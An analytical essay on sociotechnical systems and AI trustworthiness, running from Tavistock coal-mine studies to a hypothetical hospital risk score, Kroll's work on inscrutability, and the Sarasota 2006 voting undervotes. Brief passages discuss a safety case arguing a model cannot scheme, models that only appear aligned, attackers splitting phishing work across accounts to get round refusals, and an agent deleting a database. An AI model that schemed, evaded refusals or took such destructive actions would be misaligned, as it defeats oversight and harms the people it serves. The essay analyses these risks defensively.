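# Sociotechnical Analysis of AI: Finding Where Trust Is Needed

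## What is a sociotechnical system, and what does it mean to call one trustworthy?

A sociotechnical system is a set of people, organisations, rules and tools that together produce an outcome, and that an analyst studies as one unit. Examples include a coal mine, a bank's payment network and a hospital ward. The idea comes from British industrial research of around 1950. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since applied it to the new question of when people can safely depend on software that makes or shapes decisions about them. They argue mainly that analysts should study the whole system, find the places where an unnoticed failure would hurt someone, and concentrate scrutiny there instead of on the software's internals, meaning its code or the numbers it has learned from data.

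In a hypothetical but ordinary hospital ward, a nurse measures a patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and breathing rate every few hours and types them into the electronic record. Software from an outside vendor uses these entries to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100, which estimates how likely the patient is to deteriorate over the next day. Hospital policy requires the nurse to call a doctor if the score is 60 or higher. The vendor updates the software a few times a year.

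One night a patient gets worse and no doctor comes. Perhaps the software gave a low score to someone who was plainly ill. Perhaps a hurried nurse copied the breathing rate from the previous round. The latest update may have changed the scale, so that patients who used to score 65 now score 50, while the hospital kept its alarm threshold at 60. Or perhaps the alarm sounded, but the nurse had heard forty false alarms that week and finished another job first. Inspecting the software might reveal a bad prediction, but it could easily miss the change of scale, since the new scale may be correct and only the hospital's threshold out of date. It would not reveal the copied breathing rate or the ignored alarm.

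*Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) describes a diagnostic tool that a doctor considers trustworthy and a patient does not. The patient still has to depend on the doctor, the tool and the company that supplies it, and can check almost nothing about them.

### Where the idea came from

In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London was looking for ways to raise productivity in British industry. Coal was the main source of power, and the newly nationalised mines were doing badly. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that output was not keeping pace with mechanisation, that men were leaving for the factories, and that absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported that the men at one seam worked in small groups,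 swapped jobs and shifts, and largely supervised themselves. Accidents there were infrequent and output was high.

This was a striking contrast with the usual way of mechanising a mine. Before machinery, a small group was responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal. Under the "longwall" method, men worked a long face of coal in successive shifts, each doing one job in the cycle, and supervisors had to coordinate them. Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, examined how this arrangement affected the men. The field's founding paper is about the conventional method because the regional coal board objected to any mention of the successful seam.

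Trist concluded that researchers had been studying the wrong unit, and proposed analysing and designing the work system as a whole, people and equipment together. He regarded economic performance and job satisfaction as results of how well the two fitted each other. Engineers had been designing whatever organisation the machinery seemed to require, and managers then tried to make up for the harm to workers with better terms of employment or "human relations". Trist counted hospitals among the places where his approach applies. A Tavistock project in a large teaching hospital found that nursing had been divided into narrow tasks, much as industrial work had been.

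The mines also illustrate emergent properties, which no part of a system has on its own because they arise from how the parts interact. Safety is the standard example. A roof prop can be strong or weak, but whether the men beneath it are safe also depends on who set it, how rushed they were, and what the next shift does around it.

Trist, Higgin and colleagues came close to isolating this effect in *Alternative Work Organizations*. They compared two longwall panels in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and roles. On the conventional panel, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each paid for its own task. On the "composite" panel, 41 men formed one group, shared one pay packet equally and rotated through tasks and shifts. The conventional panel reached 78% of its estimated potential output, after an allowance for its poorer haulage, and the composite panel reached 95%.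 The conventional panel lost 6.8% of possible shifts to accidents, and the composite panel lost 3.2%.

Fillers shovelled coal on to the conveyor and set roof supports as they cleared the face. On the conventional panel their pay depended on the tons they filled, and they cared little how their supports affected the pullers, who came next to move the conveyor forward. Badly set supports made extra work for the pullers, who had little reason to object because they were paid for it. On the composite panel, a man who set a support badly might be working beside it himself the following week.

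This compared only two panels, and Trist and colleagues claim only that it establishes the direction of the difference, not its size. The composite men had also chosen their own workmates, which could account for part of the gap. A second comparison partly addresses this problem, because it looked at two composite panels in the same pit, both with self-selected teams, the same machinery and the same pay agreement. On one, the men had drifted into fixed tasks and places, while on the other they kept rotating. When the workload rose steeply in the last months, single days off doubled on the panel with fixed places, and accidents leading to a day off increased. The rotating panel showed no change larger than chance.

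The parts still matter, because a rotten prop will fail under any pay scheme. But sound parts do not guarantee a safe system. In the hospital, the rescaled software can be accurate, the nurse can follow the policy exactly, and the policy can have been sensible when the managers wrote it, yet the patient can still go unseen.

By about 1960, Tavistock researchers were describing workers in chemical plants and power stations who stood outside the process and spent their shifts monitoring, interpreting and adjusting it. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators were confused about what was happening inside the plant, and the safety theories of the time could not explain why. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods responded in 1983 by proposing cognitive systems engineering. They thought existing work focused too much on the exchange between a person and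 a computer. They proposed treating people and machines as a single unit, a joint cognitive system, that does cognitive work such as noticing a fault, diagnosing it and deciding what to do.

That changes what counts as a good tool. A designer who thinks about one user and one screen asks whether the nurse can read the score, while someone studying the joint system asks whether the nurse and software together can tell that a patient is getting worse. The software has three days of measurements, and the nurse has seen that the patient has gone grey and stopped talking. If a low score leads the nurse to discount what she has seen, the pair performs worse than she would have alone, even though the score is easy to read and accurate for most patients.

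### Model, AI system and sociotechnical system

Much confusion about trustworthy AI comes from using one name for three things of different scope. The model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. In the hospital, it is the formula that takes vital signs and returns a number. The AI system is the model together with the software, data, interface and safeguards around it, which here include the feed from the electronic record, the display and the alarm. The sociotechnical system also includes the nurse, the doctors, the threshold of 60, the staffing rota, the vendor and its contract with the hospital.

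Usage of the term "AI system" varies. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, apply it to the whole sociotechnical system, as do Duenser and Douglas, so a vendor and a philosopher who both praise a trustworthy AI system may mean different things. For Kudina and van de Poel, sociotechnical systems consist of technologies, human agents and institutions, by which they mean rules rather than organisations, including the unwritten rules of habit and culture. For AI they add two elements from van de Poel's earlier work: artificial agents, which adapt to their surroundings without anyone deciding that they should, and the technical rules that govern how such agents interact with each other and with other technologies. A risk score that retrained itself every month on the hospital's own records would count as an artificial agent, because its behaviour could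 change without anyone on the ward or at the vendor choosing the change.

Their main example is a government agency that uses an algorithm to look for welfare fraud. The algorithm may satisfy a mathematical measure of fairness, but there are several such measures, they conflict, and choosing between them requires first knowing who is most vulnerable to a wrong accusation. Even with a well-chosen measure, how people are treated depends on whether officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency puts more weight on catching fraud or on sparing the innocent, and whether a citizen can object, supply evidence and appeal. Two agencies could use the same model and treat claimants very differently. Fairness in the sense that matters to a claimant is therefore a property of the largest of the three objects, as is the safety of the hospital patient.

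### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust, in the broad sense, is relying on a person or tool while exposed to harm if they fail. Duenser and Douglas collect definitions from several disciplines and find uncertainty and risk in all of them. One definition they quote, from research on organisations, describes a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" that party. Monitoring and control matter here because someone who can watch every step and intervene in time has little need to trust.

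Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that justify such reliance, whether or not anyone trusts the system. People can trust a tool beyond its abilities and misuse it, or trust a good tool too little and leave it unused. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish the qualities a system has from those people perceive in it, and add that engineers can build a reliable system but cannot program people to trust it.

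They also separate the attitude of trust from trusting behaviour. In one cross-cultural study, still a preprint, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but revised their own judgements about equally after advice from either. The behaviour matters more for the patient. A nurse who says in a survey that she distrusts the score, but walks past a bed because the score is low, has relied on it.

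Research on trust in AI has focused heavily on making the tool's workings visible. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with principles of AI ethics. Of these, 108 discussed it in relation to transparency and explainability, compared with 23 for accountability and 23 for reliability and safety. Many of the papers assumed that explanations would build trust. The available evidence for this was unclear, and Everett and colleagues still called it mixed three years later. An explanation that raises trust is an improvement only if the tool deserves that trust.

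Philosophers often use "trust" more narrowly and distinguish it from reliance. Relying on something means counting on it to keep behaving as it has, without thinking it owes anyone anything. A climber relies on her rope. If it snaps, she is hurt, but only a person can have betrayed her, such as a friend who promised to check the rope and didn't.

### Can a machine be trustworthy?

On the reliance-only view, trust in the narrow sense requires someone capable of betrayal, so it seems a mistake to speak of trusting a risk score at all. According to Everett and colleagues, defenders of this view hold that genuine trust is a response to good will or to commitments that the trusted party recognises, and that AI has neither. One slogan from this literature is that "people trust people, not technology". The view also reflects a practical worry that blaming the score for letting a patient down draws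 attention away from the people who built it, bought it and set the threshold. Duenser and Douglas share this worry, and hold that an AI system may cause a bad decision while its developers remain ethically responsible for that decision.

Psychologists can partly reply that people do treat AI as something to trust. In another preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". But this is evidence about how people think and talk, and Everett and colleagues distinguish it from the question of whether trusting AI is appropriate.

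Purves, Sturm and Madock give a more ambitious answer in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)*, presented at a 2024 conference on AI and ethics. In their view, earlier accounts either limit trustworthiness to full moral agents, which makes "trustworthy AI" nonsense, or reduce it to reliability, which makes a good hammer trustworthy too. They avoid both problems by treating AI as a distributed system inside an institution and borrowing the conditions under which people reasonably trust institutions. On their account, such a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its assigned task, responds to the morally important facts of the setting, and publicly provides evidence of both. They limit this claim to AI that informs decisions about whether someone qualifies for a beneficial or harmful treatment.

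A score that helps decide who gets one of four beds in a high-dependency unit would fall within that limit. Competence would mean that the score predicts deterioration well. Responsiveness would mean, for example, that something changes when the score is found to miss patients who cannot describe their symptoms. Public evidence might be a yearly table of the hospital's missed cases. The account explains well why lists of AI principles include fairness and transparency. It is less clear whether it shows that the AI itself can be trustworthy. Staff and committees do most of the responding, so a defender of the reliance-only view could accept all three conditions but say they describe a trustworthy hospital with a reliable tool in it.

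Duenser and Douglas take a position close to that reply. They adopt a "duality of trust", in which a person relies on the technology and trusts its supplier, and extend it to everyone whose conduct matters to the person affected, including the professional who uses the tool. They also note that few patients or nurses can judge a predictive model, so they tend to transfer to it whatever they already feel about the company behind it. People on a ward can therefore trust a product because its brand is well known, even though none of them has assessed its quality.

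Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, object to treating trustworthiness as a property to engineer and certify. They see trust as a relationship, which people have with an assemblage of institutions, professionals and means of holding them to account. They draw on Ubuntu, a family of African philosophies in which a person becomes a person through relations with others. A community with a history of discrimination by hospitals may be right to distrust a certified system. They cite work by Cornelius Ewuoso on opaque AI in patient care, which identifies gaps in the information passed between AI, clinician and patient, in responsibility for the result, and in the patient's ability to make an informed decision. They propose long-term collaboration with the communities concerned, and their two cases, in healthcare and education, illustrate this approach but don't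 test whether it prevents harm. Their objection is still useful because a system can justify one group's reliance and not another's, which a certificate doesn't show.

The dispute is mainly about whether being trustworthy requires motives. Someone who thinks it does will say that the score can only be reliable, and that only the people and institutions around it can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. This disagreement makes little practical difference in the hospital, since all parties can agree that the patient is exposed to harm if the score fails and that human beings must answer for it. In the broad sense, to call a sociotechnical system trustworthy is to claim that particular people are justified in relying on it for a particular purpose. The grounds for that claim lie in the tools, the people and the rules that connect them.

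### Points of trust

Such a claim is too large to check all at once, but we can break it down by looking at points of trust. A point of trust is a person, tool, record or rule whose unnoticed failure would let a harm through. The most important part of this definition is that the failure goes unnoticed. If the screen showing the risk scores goes blank, every nurse on the ward sees it and goes back to judging patients by eye. That may be dangerous, but the staff know they have a problem. A screen that keeps showing yesterday's scores is far worse, because nurses may rely on them without realizing they are out of date.

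On the invented ward, the points of trust include at least these:

| The patient depends on | A failure that nobody notices | What could bring it to light |
|---|---|---|
| The measurements | A nurse copies the breathing rate from the last round | A repeat measurement by someone else |
| The model | Scores run too low for a kind of patient rare in the training data | A comparison of past scores with what happened to those patients |
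| The vendor's update | The scale changes and the threshold stays at 60 | A trial of the new version on last month's patients |
| The nurse's response | After many false alarms, the nurse stops hurrying | A log of alarms set against calls to doctors |
| The policy | At night no doctor is free to take the call | A count of calls that went unanswered |

Only one row concerns the model, and its check compares outputs with outcomes, without anyone having to read the model's parameters. This is a first argument against inspecting the software alone. The table took only a few minutes' thought about a simple ward. For real systems, analysts use more disciplined methods, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which works from a diagram of who or what controls whom.

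Whether something is a point of trust depends on what surrounds it. A patient depends less on a nurse's measurements if a bedside sensor takes the same readings independently and an alarm sounds when the two disagree. But the patient now depends on that alarm, and on someone keeping it switched on. If the hospital instead asks a colleague to repeat each measurement, it doesn't need to trust the nurse as much, but it now has to trust the colleague, who may start copying the nurse's figures after a few months without discrepancies.

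## Why is inspecting the software not enough?

The hospital ward is invented, and anyone can invent a ward where most of the trouble lies outside the model. To show that real systems deserve the same treatment, we need a general argument. It comes down to four premises:

1. When people ask whether they can trust an AI system, they are asking about outcomes in use, meaning what happens to someone once the system is at work.
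2. Those outcomes depend partly on facts that nobody will find in the code or the learned parameters, such as who acts on an output and what they do next.
3. Reading the internals of a learned model is costly and often inconclusive.
4. Evidence that a system is fit for its purpose exists elsewhere: in its stated purpose, its tests, its inputs and its results.

An analyst should therefore start with the whole system and inspect the software's internals when something found at the system level gives a reason to.

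This argument is often confused with three shorter claims: that we cannot look inside a model, that we do not need to, and that looking is not sufficient. With a car, for example, a mechanic can open the engine, may not need to open it to find out whether the car stops in time, and will not learn from it whether the driver is drunk. The premises about outcomes and outside facts show that looking is not sufficient, even if reading a model took no effort. They don't show that looking is impossible or pointless.

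### Outcomes in use

The first premise has wide support among people who work on AI safety. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting for the US National Science Foundation, records that participants defined safety in different ways but agreed that the harm from an unsafe action depends on its context. A robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. The robot's software is identical in both places, so inspecting it could not distinguish the two cases.

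One might object that people also care about how a decision is made. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) discusses a lender whose model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes, and so tend to repay. Nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and Kroll thinks validation should reject such a model however strong the correlation, just as it should reject one that relies on race or religion. An applicant who gets the right decision on improper grounds may still have reason to complain.

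The premise still holds if "outcomes" includes being judged on improper grounds. A reviewer can learn a lot about those grounds by asking what information the model receives, without reading any parameters. But a list of inputs can mislead, because a model that never receives an applicant's race may receive a postcode that largely reveals it. The reviewer then has to compare results across groups or look at how the model uses the postcode.

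### Reliability and safety

The second premise draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who pioneered system safety, the study of how to keep hazards out of complex systems. She distinguishes reliability from safety. A component is reliable if it keeps meeting its specification, while a system is safe if its operation doesn't lead to losses, meaning outcomes that the people concerned regard as unacceptable. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this distinction to AI and adopts her first lesson, that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

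One of his examples is software that predicts where crime will occur. Such software can do harm without any part failing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two districts each have 100 offences a month. Officers patrol the first district three times as heavily, so they record 30 offences there and 10 in the second. A model that learns from these records forecasts 30 and 10. Commanders assign patrols accordingly, and officers record 30 and 10 again the next month. The model has forecast recorded offences, as specified, the database has stored every record correctly, and the officers have gone where their commanders sent them. Yet an offender in the first district is three times as likely to end up in the records, and each month of data makes the heavier patrols there look better justified.

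Developers can try to correct the model's outputs for bias. Dobbe points out that this doesn't change the officers' discretion, so heavily policed neighbourhoods will still see more arrests, and records of those arrests may then become training data for the next model.

Reliability can make things worse. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives the example of someone using facial recognition to persecute a minority. More accurate software would make the persecution more effective. He also describes unreliable software that does little harm. Weather models used in aviation are sometimes wrong, but crews can update the forecast with real-time measurements, and pilots train for sudden changes. A wrong forecast may cost money, but someone usually notices it in time.

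The policing model should have forecast offences, but it forecast recorded offences instead. A software engineer could fairly call this a bad specification, and therefore a fault in the software. But inspecting the software would not have been enough to correct it, because writing a better specification required knowing how the patrols worked, and the code contains no information about that.

Component reliability still matters. The weather forecast can safely be unreliable only because the instruments and the pilots are reliable enough to make up for it. If the instruments failed, the quality of the forecast would matter a great deal. Leveson's distinction means that we can't infer a system's safety from the reliability of its parts, but some systems will be unsafe unless particular parts are very reliable.

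The premise is even easier to defend for systems built on large language models, because the same model behaves differently depending on what surrounds it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists prompts, retrieved documents, available tools and the way users work among the influences. It also notes that an outside company often maintains the model and may update it without the system owner's control. An owner who certified the system in March may therefore be running a different version in June. The invented hospital had this problem when the vendor changed the scale of its score.

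Leading developers can leave such facts out too. Google DeepMind argued that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals that its developers don't share. It did so in a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its long-term memory, tools, guardrails and scaffold (the software that lets a model work through a task in steps). The safety case applied to "internal deployment" but did not fully explain which teams would use the model, what for, or under what oversight. Without that information, it is hard to assess an argument about what a model cannot do, because a model with tools and memory may be able to do things that the model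 alone cannot.

### Can anyone look inside?

The third premise is true of only some models. If the hospital's risk score is a weighted sum of four vital signs, a doctor could see in a minute how much weight it gives to breathing rate. A large language model has billions of parameters. Their values come from training rather than from an engineer's decisions, so a reviewer can't look up the reason for any of them. Dobbe reports that the International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts, found some progress but concluded that researchers were still far from understanding the internals of large models. That was at the start of 2025, and better tools could make the premise less true.

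*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes much further. It argues that we cannot see what the valuable part of a language model is doing internally, so we can't distinguish a model that has the aims its developers intended from one that has learned to appear that way. It recommends no longer relying on the model's inclinations and instead limiting what it can do, for example through permission controls, which work the same way whatever is happening inside the model.

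Kroll calls the idea of a wholly inscrutable system a category error, because people who hold it look for understanding in the machinery, when the responsibility lies with those who decided to use it. The people who chose the system had a purpose for it and reasons to think it adequate, and those reasons can be examined even if the machinery is hard to follow. If they had no such reasons, Kroll calls what they did "malpractice".

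Kroll gives the example of an online advertising company that may be unable to explain why a particular person saw a particular advert, but carefully measures whether its system brings in clicks and revenue. In his view, the company could have built the system to also track individual adverts, and chose not to. He makes a similar argument about software that gives different results on different runs. Computers are deterministic, so engineers can record what they need to reproduce a result, and if they don't, that is also a choice. He answers the objection that some systems are too complex to understand by arguing that aircraft are complex and still come with strong guarantees of safety.

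How well this works depends on the kind of opacity. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of it, which *SoK* (2023) summarises as deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the way algorithms operate at scale. Secrecy is a choice, and illiteracy is partly one, because an organisation can write its documents for lay readers or pay an independent expert to advise them, though it can't train every patient in statistics.

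Kroll's claim is least convincing for scale. A hospital that uses a large language model to summarise patient notes has chosen an opaque tool over a form with fixed fields, and it should answer for that choice. But it can't keep the model and simply choose to understand it. The comparison with aircraft doesn't quite fit either, since engineers design an aircraft part by part to meet stated requirements, while developers train a language model and then find out what it can do. Kroll accepts that the mechanisms of learned models are generally difficult to understand, and that good methods for testing the models from the inside were far from settled when he wrote. He establishes who is responsible for opacity, but not that those people can always remove it.

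Still, Kroll and the 2026 preprint agree that a hospital need not wait until someone has deciphered a model before deciding whether to use it. The preprint describes the internals as unreadable and recommends controls that don't depend on reading them, while Kroll considers no system wholly inscrutable and recommends examining a system's purposes and results.

### Evidence outside the code

For the fourth premise, Kroll describes two ways to understand a system, using terms from logic. An intensional definition of a collection gives its membership rule, such as "numbers divisible by two", while an extensional definition lists its members (2, 4, 6 and so on). We can likewise understand a system intensionally, through what its designers wanted and how they tried to achieve it, or extensionally, through its inputs, outputs and outcomes.

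The intensional route starts by asking who set the design requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and how they know that the system meets its requirements in practice. On the ward, a reviewer would ask who picked the threshold of 60, whether they considered how many alarms a night shift can answer, and which patients the vendor used for its tests. Builders of safety-critical systems already collect much of this material in assurance cases, documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. Ordinary software developers often keep fewer records. Kroll thinks we should be suspicious of any system that significantly affects people and has too little documentation.

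The extensional route is to examine what the system does in the world, which its designers may not have foreseen. Kroll's main example is COMPAS, a program that scores people arrested in the United States on how likely they are to be arrested again. Its scores inform bail decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with later arrests and found that, among people who were not arrested again, Black people had been rated high-risk nearly twice as often as white people.

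Kroll notes that this gap follows mathematically from the groups' different arrest rates and the designers' requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone. In an invented example with two groups of 1,000 people, police later arrest 60% of the people with high scores and 20% of those with low scores in each group, so a score means the same thing in both. If police later arrest 50% of the first group overall and 40% of the second, then 750 people in the first group and 500 in the second must have high scores.

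| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with high scores | 750 | 500 |
| People not arrested again | 500 | 600 |
| Of these, people who had high scores | 300 | 200 |
| Share wrongly rated high-risk | 60% | 33% |

Nothing in this scoring formula is broken, and someone who read every weight in it would still not find the gap. The gap comes from the arrest rates, which are facts about the world, and from the designers' decision that scores should mean the same thing for every group. ProPublica needed only the scores and the arrest records to find it. To decide what to do about it, we have to ask why the designers preferred scores with equal meaning to equal rates of wrongful high ratings.

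Kroll acknowledges that people who need design information usually can't get it, and that an audit of inputs and outputs can never guarantee a complete picture of the mechanism. An audit also describes the past, and the world may change in ways that undermine the designers' assumptions, so someone has to keep measuring. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A better score can show what a model can do at one moment but miss problems that build up over long conversations, through stored memories or after an update.

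General-purpose language models create another difficulty for the intensional route. Kroll, writing before they came into wide use, assumes that a system has a purpose against which we can judge it. Dobbe applies Leveson's phrase "the curse of flexibility" to models that companies offer as a basis for almost any product. According to Leveson, the worst trouble comes when no one has a clear idea of what a program is for or what it must never do. A company that sells a general-purpose model can't list the requirements for every use, but a hospital that uses it to summarise patient notes can list its own. Most of the evidence of fitness therefore has to come from the organisation that uses the model. Dobbe recommends using something simpler in many safety-critical settings.

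Kroll proposes that regulators require organisations to record and disclose their assumptions, design choices and grounds for judging a computer system adequate, instead of seeking an explanation for each thing the system does. He doesn't think an individual right to explanation would achieve this. An explanation given to one defendant would not reveal the gap in the COMPAS scores, which only appears across a large group, and it would give that defendant no more power over the court. Explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing, because people tend to believe what comes out of a machine.

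He would judge explanations by whether people perform a task better with them. This moves attention from the software to people and their tools together, "concentrating analysis on where trustworthiness is necessary". He also wants a theory of software malpractice, similar to medical malpractice, to cover bad outcomes that more responsible conduct would have avoided. He admits almost nobody had worked out what conduct would be responsible enough.

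We may still need to inspect the software for some questions, but for many there is good evidence elsewhere. Election researchers go further and try to design voting systems so that an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable error in the result. This property is called software independence.

### Seeing without power

Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue in *Seeing without knowing* that even if a vendor opened up its model completely, this would fall short of what people want from transparency. They describe ten limitations of transparency as an ideal for holding algorithmic systems to account, three of which bear most directly on inspecting software.

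*Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* (Bates, Kennedy and Medina Perea, 2023) recounts the argument that the ideal of transparency assumes we come to know a system by seeing inside it, although even developers don't always fully understand their own systems. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) adds that information about a model may give people a false sense of power if they can't understand it or act on it.

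The ideal also assumes that a system won't change while we inspect it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) includes this among the flawed assumptions that Ananny and Crawford identify. A hospital could publish its risk formula in January, and by June the vendor might have updated it twice. Even if the formula stayed the same, the staff might have started responding to it differently.

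The most serious limitation is that someone who sees and understands a fault may lack the power to get it fixed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) favours more disclosure by AI companies but, drawing on Ananny and Crawford, concedes that organisations often don't change bad practices without public pressure or concerted government scrutiny. An organisation can even use disclosure to avoid change, by answering every complaint with the reply that the information was available all along.

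This last limitation applies beyond code. Suppose the hospital publishes a yearly table of patients the risk score missed, which is the kind of evidence Kroll recommends. The table shows that the score often misses patients who don't speak English. If no regulator reads it and those patients have no way to complain, the score will go on missing them. Kroll recognizes this problem too, and calls a system opaque in another sense when the authorities have the necessary data but fail to act on it. So disclosing purposes and results instead of the software isn't enough. Some person or body must also have the authority to respond, which makes them another point of trust.

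Ananny and Crawford's argument is conceptual, and it doesn't show that transparency is useless. *Rideshare Transparency* (2024) reads it as a reason to focus on relationships and context when holding a system to account, and still calls for more disclosure by ride-hailing companies. Bates and colleagues take up Ananny and Crawford's suggestion to treat the limits of transparency as "openings". They tried to write clear public accounts of data systems at Britain's welfare department, its health service and the BBC, but ran into a lack of access to information, uncertainty about the systems and a shortage of resources. Their proposals include stronger legal rights to information and a say for the public in what organisations disclose. An outsider may well need to see inside a system before she can challenge it, but she also needs some means of acting on what she sees.

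### Is safety a property of the model?

The argument so far has mostly concerned systems that make decisions about people. A related dispute is over whether developers can prevent misuse by making the model itself safe. It started with *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They use the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment.

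An attacker asks a language model for a message telling an employee about an urgent project deadline and requesting that they open the attached file. Honest colleagues send each other such messages every day. The harmful part is the attachment, which the attacker never shows to the model. Developers therefore could not stop the model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails altogether. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also expect monitoring accounts to work better than judging single requests, because hundreds of past requests give an analyst much more evidence than one.

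They write mainly about misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to many other failures, including accidents and bias. They agree that it makes sense to study models to understand the harm done when people rely too heavily on flawed legal or medical advice. Even for misuse they allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They add that testing and aligning models still has value.

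In the phishing example, how much context the model has also depends on how much of the job it does. If an attacker asks an AI agent to build the fake login page, write the email and send it, the harmful material is in the agent's own working files, and developers have something to train it to refuse. A careful attacker can get round this by splitting the work between several accounts, but the model won't lack context in every use.

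O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agrees with several of their points but considers their title too sweeping. He says safety is sometimes a property of the model, in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model directly. Other measures belong in the surrounding system or the place where people use it. He thinks choosing where to intervene takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either approach are unhelpful.

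Much of this disagreement comes from different uses of the word "property". Narayanan and Kapoor mean that we can't tell whether a model is safe without specifying a context, while O'Keefe means that changing the model can sometimes make people safer. Both can be true, just as replacing a rotten roof prop makes a coal mine safer even though nobody can judge the mine's safety by examining one prop.

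Later work at OpenAI fits both views. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) say the company traditionally trained its models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. This worked well for openly malicious requests but was brittle when the user's intention was unclear. In biology and cybersecurity, the same question may come from a student or an attacker, and a general answer may be safe when a detailed one isn't. They instead train the model to focus more on the safety of its answer and less on guessing the user's intention. They accept that intentions are often hidden, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, and still find something useful to change in the model. But this training can't help much with the phishing email, where the text is harmless and only the attachment does damage.

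*AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in what surrounds it, such as its software, permissions and oversight, and allows for measures against both. An agent that deletes a customer database might have misunderstood its instructions, but it must also have had permission to delete it. The company may want to fix both problems, and it can probably withdraw the permission within a day.

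### Where to begin, and when to look inside

The four premises support starting with the whole system because doing so helps an analyst see which questions about the model are worth asking. Suppose a hospital compares past scores with patient outcomes and finds that the score often misses people who take beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart. The hospital then knows to ask the vendor how much the score depends on a fast pulse. If the model is a simple formula, the vendor can answer by reading it. If it is a large network, the hospital can enter the same patient's measurements with different pulse rates and see how the score changes.

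But this discovery came from patients whom the score had already missed. A doctor who read the formula before the hospital bought it might have noticed the heavy reliance on pulse and thought of beta blockers. Evidence from outcomes often arrives only after someone has been harmed, so even if good evidence exists outside the software, it may come too late. If the internals are easy to read, it would be foolish to leave them until last.

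Outcomes also provide little evidence about events that are very rare, or so harmful that waiting for the first one is unacceptable. A hospital can learn from a year of false alarms, but a power grid operator can't let a year of blackouts happen in order to learn from them. The operator has to rely more on advance tests, which are poor evidence if a model behaves differently during them. In such cases the second premise still holds, because outcomes still depend on facts outside the software, but the fourth premise fails. If nothing outside the model can provide the missing evidence, someone has to inspect the model's internals.

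## When can a result be trusted without trusting the software that produced it?

In November 2006, most voters in Sarasota County, Florida, used touch-screen machines that kept no paper record of their votes. In a race for a seat in the US House of Representatives, the Republican Vern Buchanan beat the Democrat Christine Jennings by 369 votes. Facing South's *Election integrity in peril, Part 1* (2008) reports that 17,846 of the county's ballots, or 14.9%, had no vote for either candidate. The figure in neighbouring counties was about 2%.

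Barkakati (2008), in *Elections*, gives a lower share for Sarasota, 12.9% of a larger total of 142,532 ballots. The 14.9% figure probably leaves out postal ballots, which voters filled in on paper. If so, only about 2.5% of postal voters left the race blank. Jennings led by 5.5 percentage points among Sarasota voters with a recorded choice. If the roughly 15,000 extra blanks had split the same way, she would have gained about 800 votes and won the seat.

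Florida's Department of State commissioned a team of computer scientists to look for a fault in the machines' source code. After hundreds of hours of review, Yasinsac, Wagner and colleagues (2007) unanimously concluded in *Software Review and Security Analysis* that the software had not caused or contributed to the blanks. They also considered it beyond dispute that some of the blanks came from voters who had not meant to skip the race.

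Congress then asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to test the machines. GAO staff extracted the software from 115 of the 1,499 machines and found that it matched the certified version. They cast test ballots in 112 ways, and miscalibrated two touch screens to see whether the machines would record something other than what they displayed. They found no problems. Barkakati, the agency's acting chief technologist, told Congress that a machine fault was now much less likely, but that absolute assurance was impossible because nobody could recreate the conditions of the election. He left open whether voters had skipped the race deliberately or had trouble with the ballot.

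The layout of the ballot is a plausible cause of the blanks. *Florida 2006* describes a first screen with only the Senate race, under a bright blue banner. The second screen began with the House race, which had two lines of choices and no banner. Below it were a banner and 13 lines for the governor's race. Gelman (2006), in *Undervotes in Florida*, reproduces the abstract of a study by Laurin Frisina and colleagues, who were almost certain that the way Sarasota presented its ballot had caused the blanks. The share of blanks also fell on election day, after the county asked poll workers to remind voters to review their ballots.

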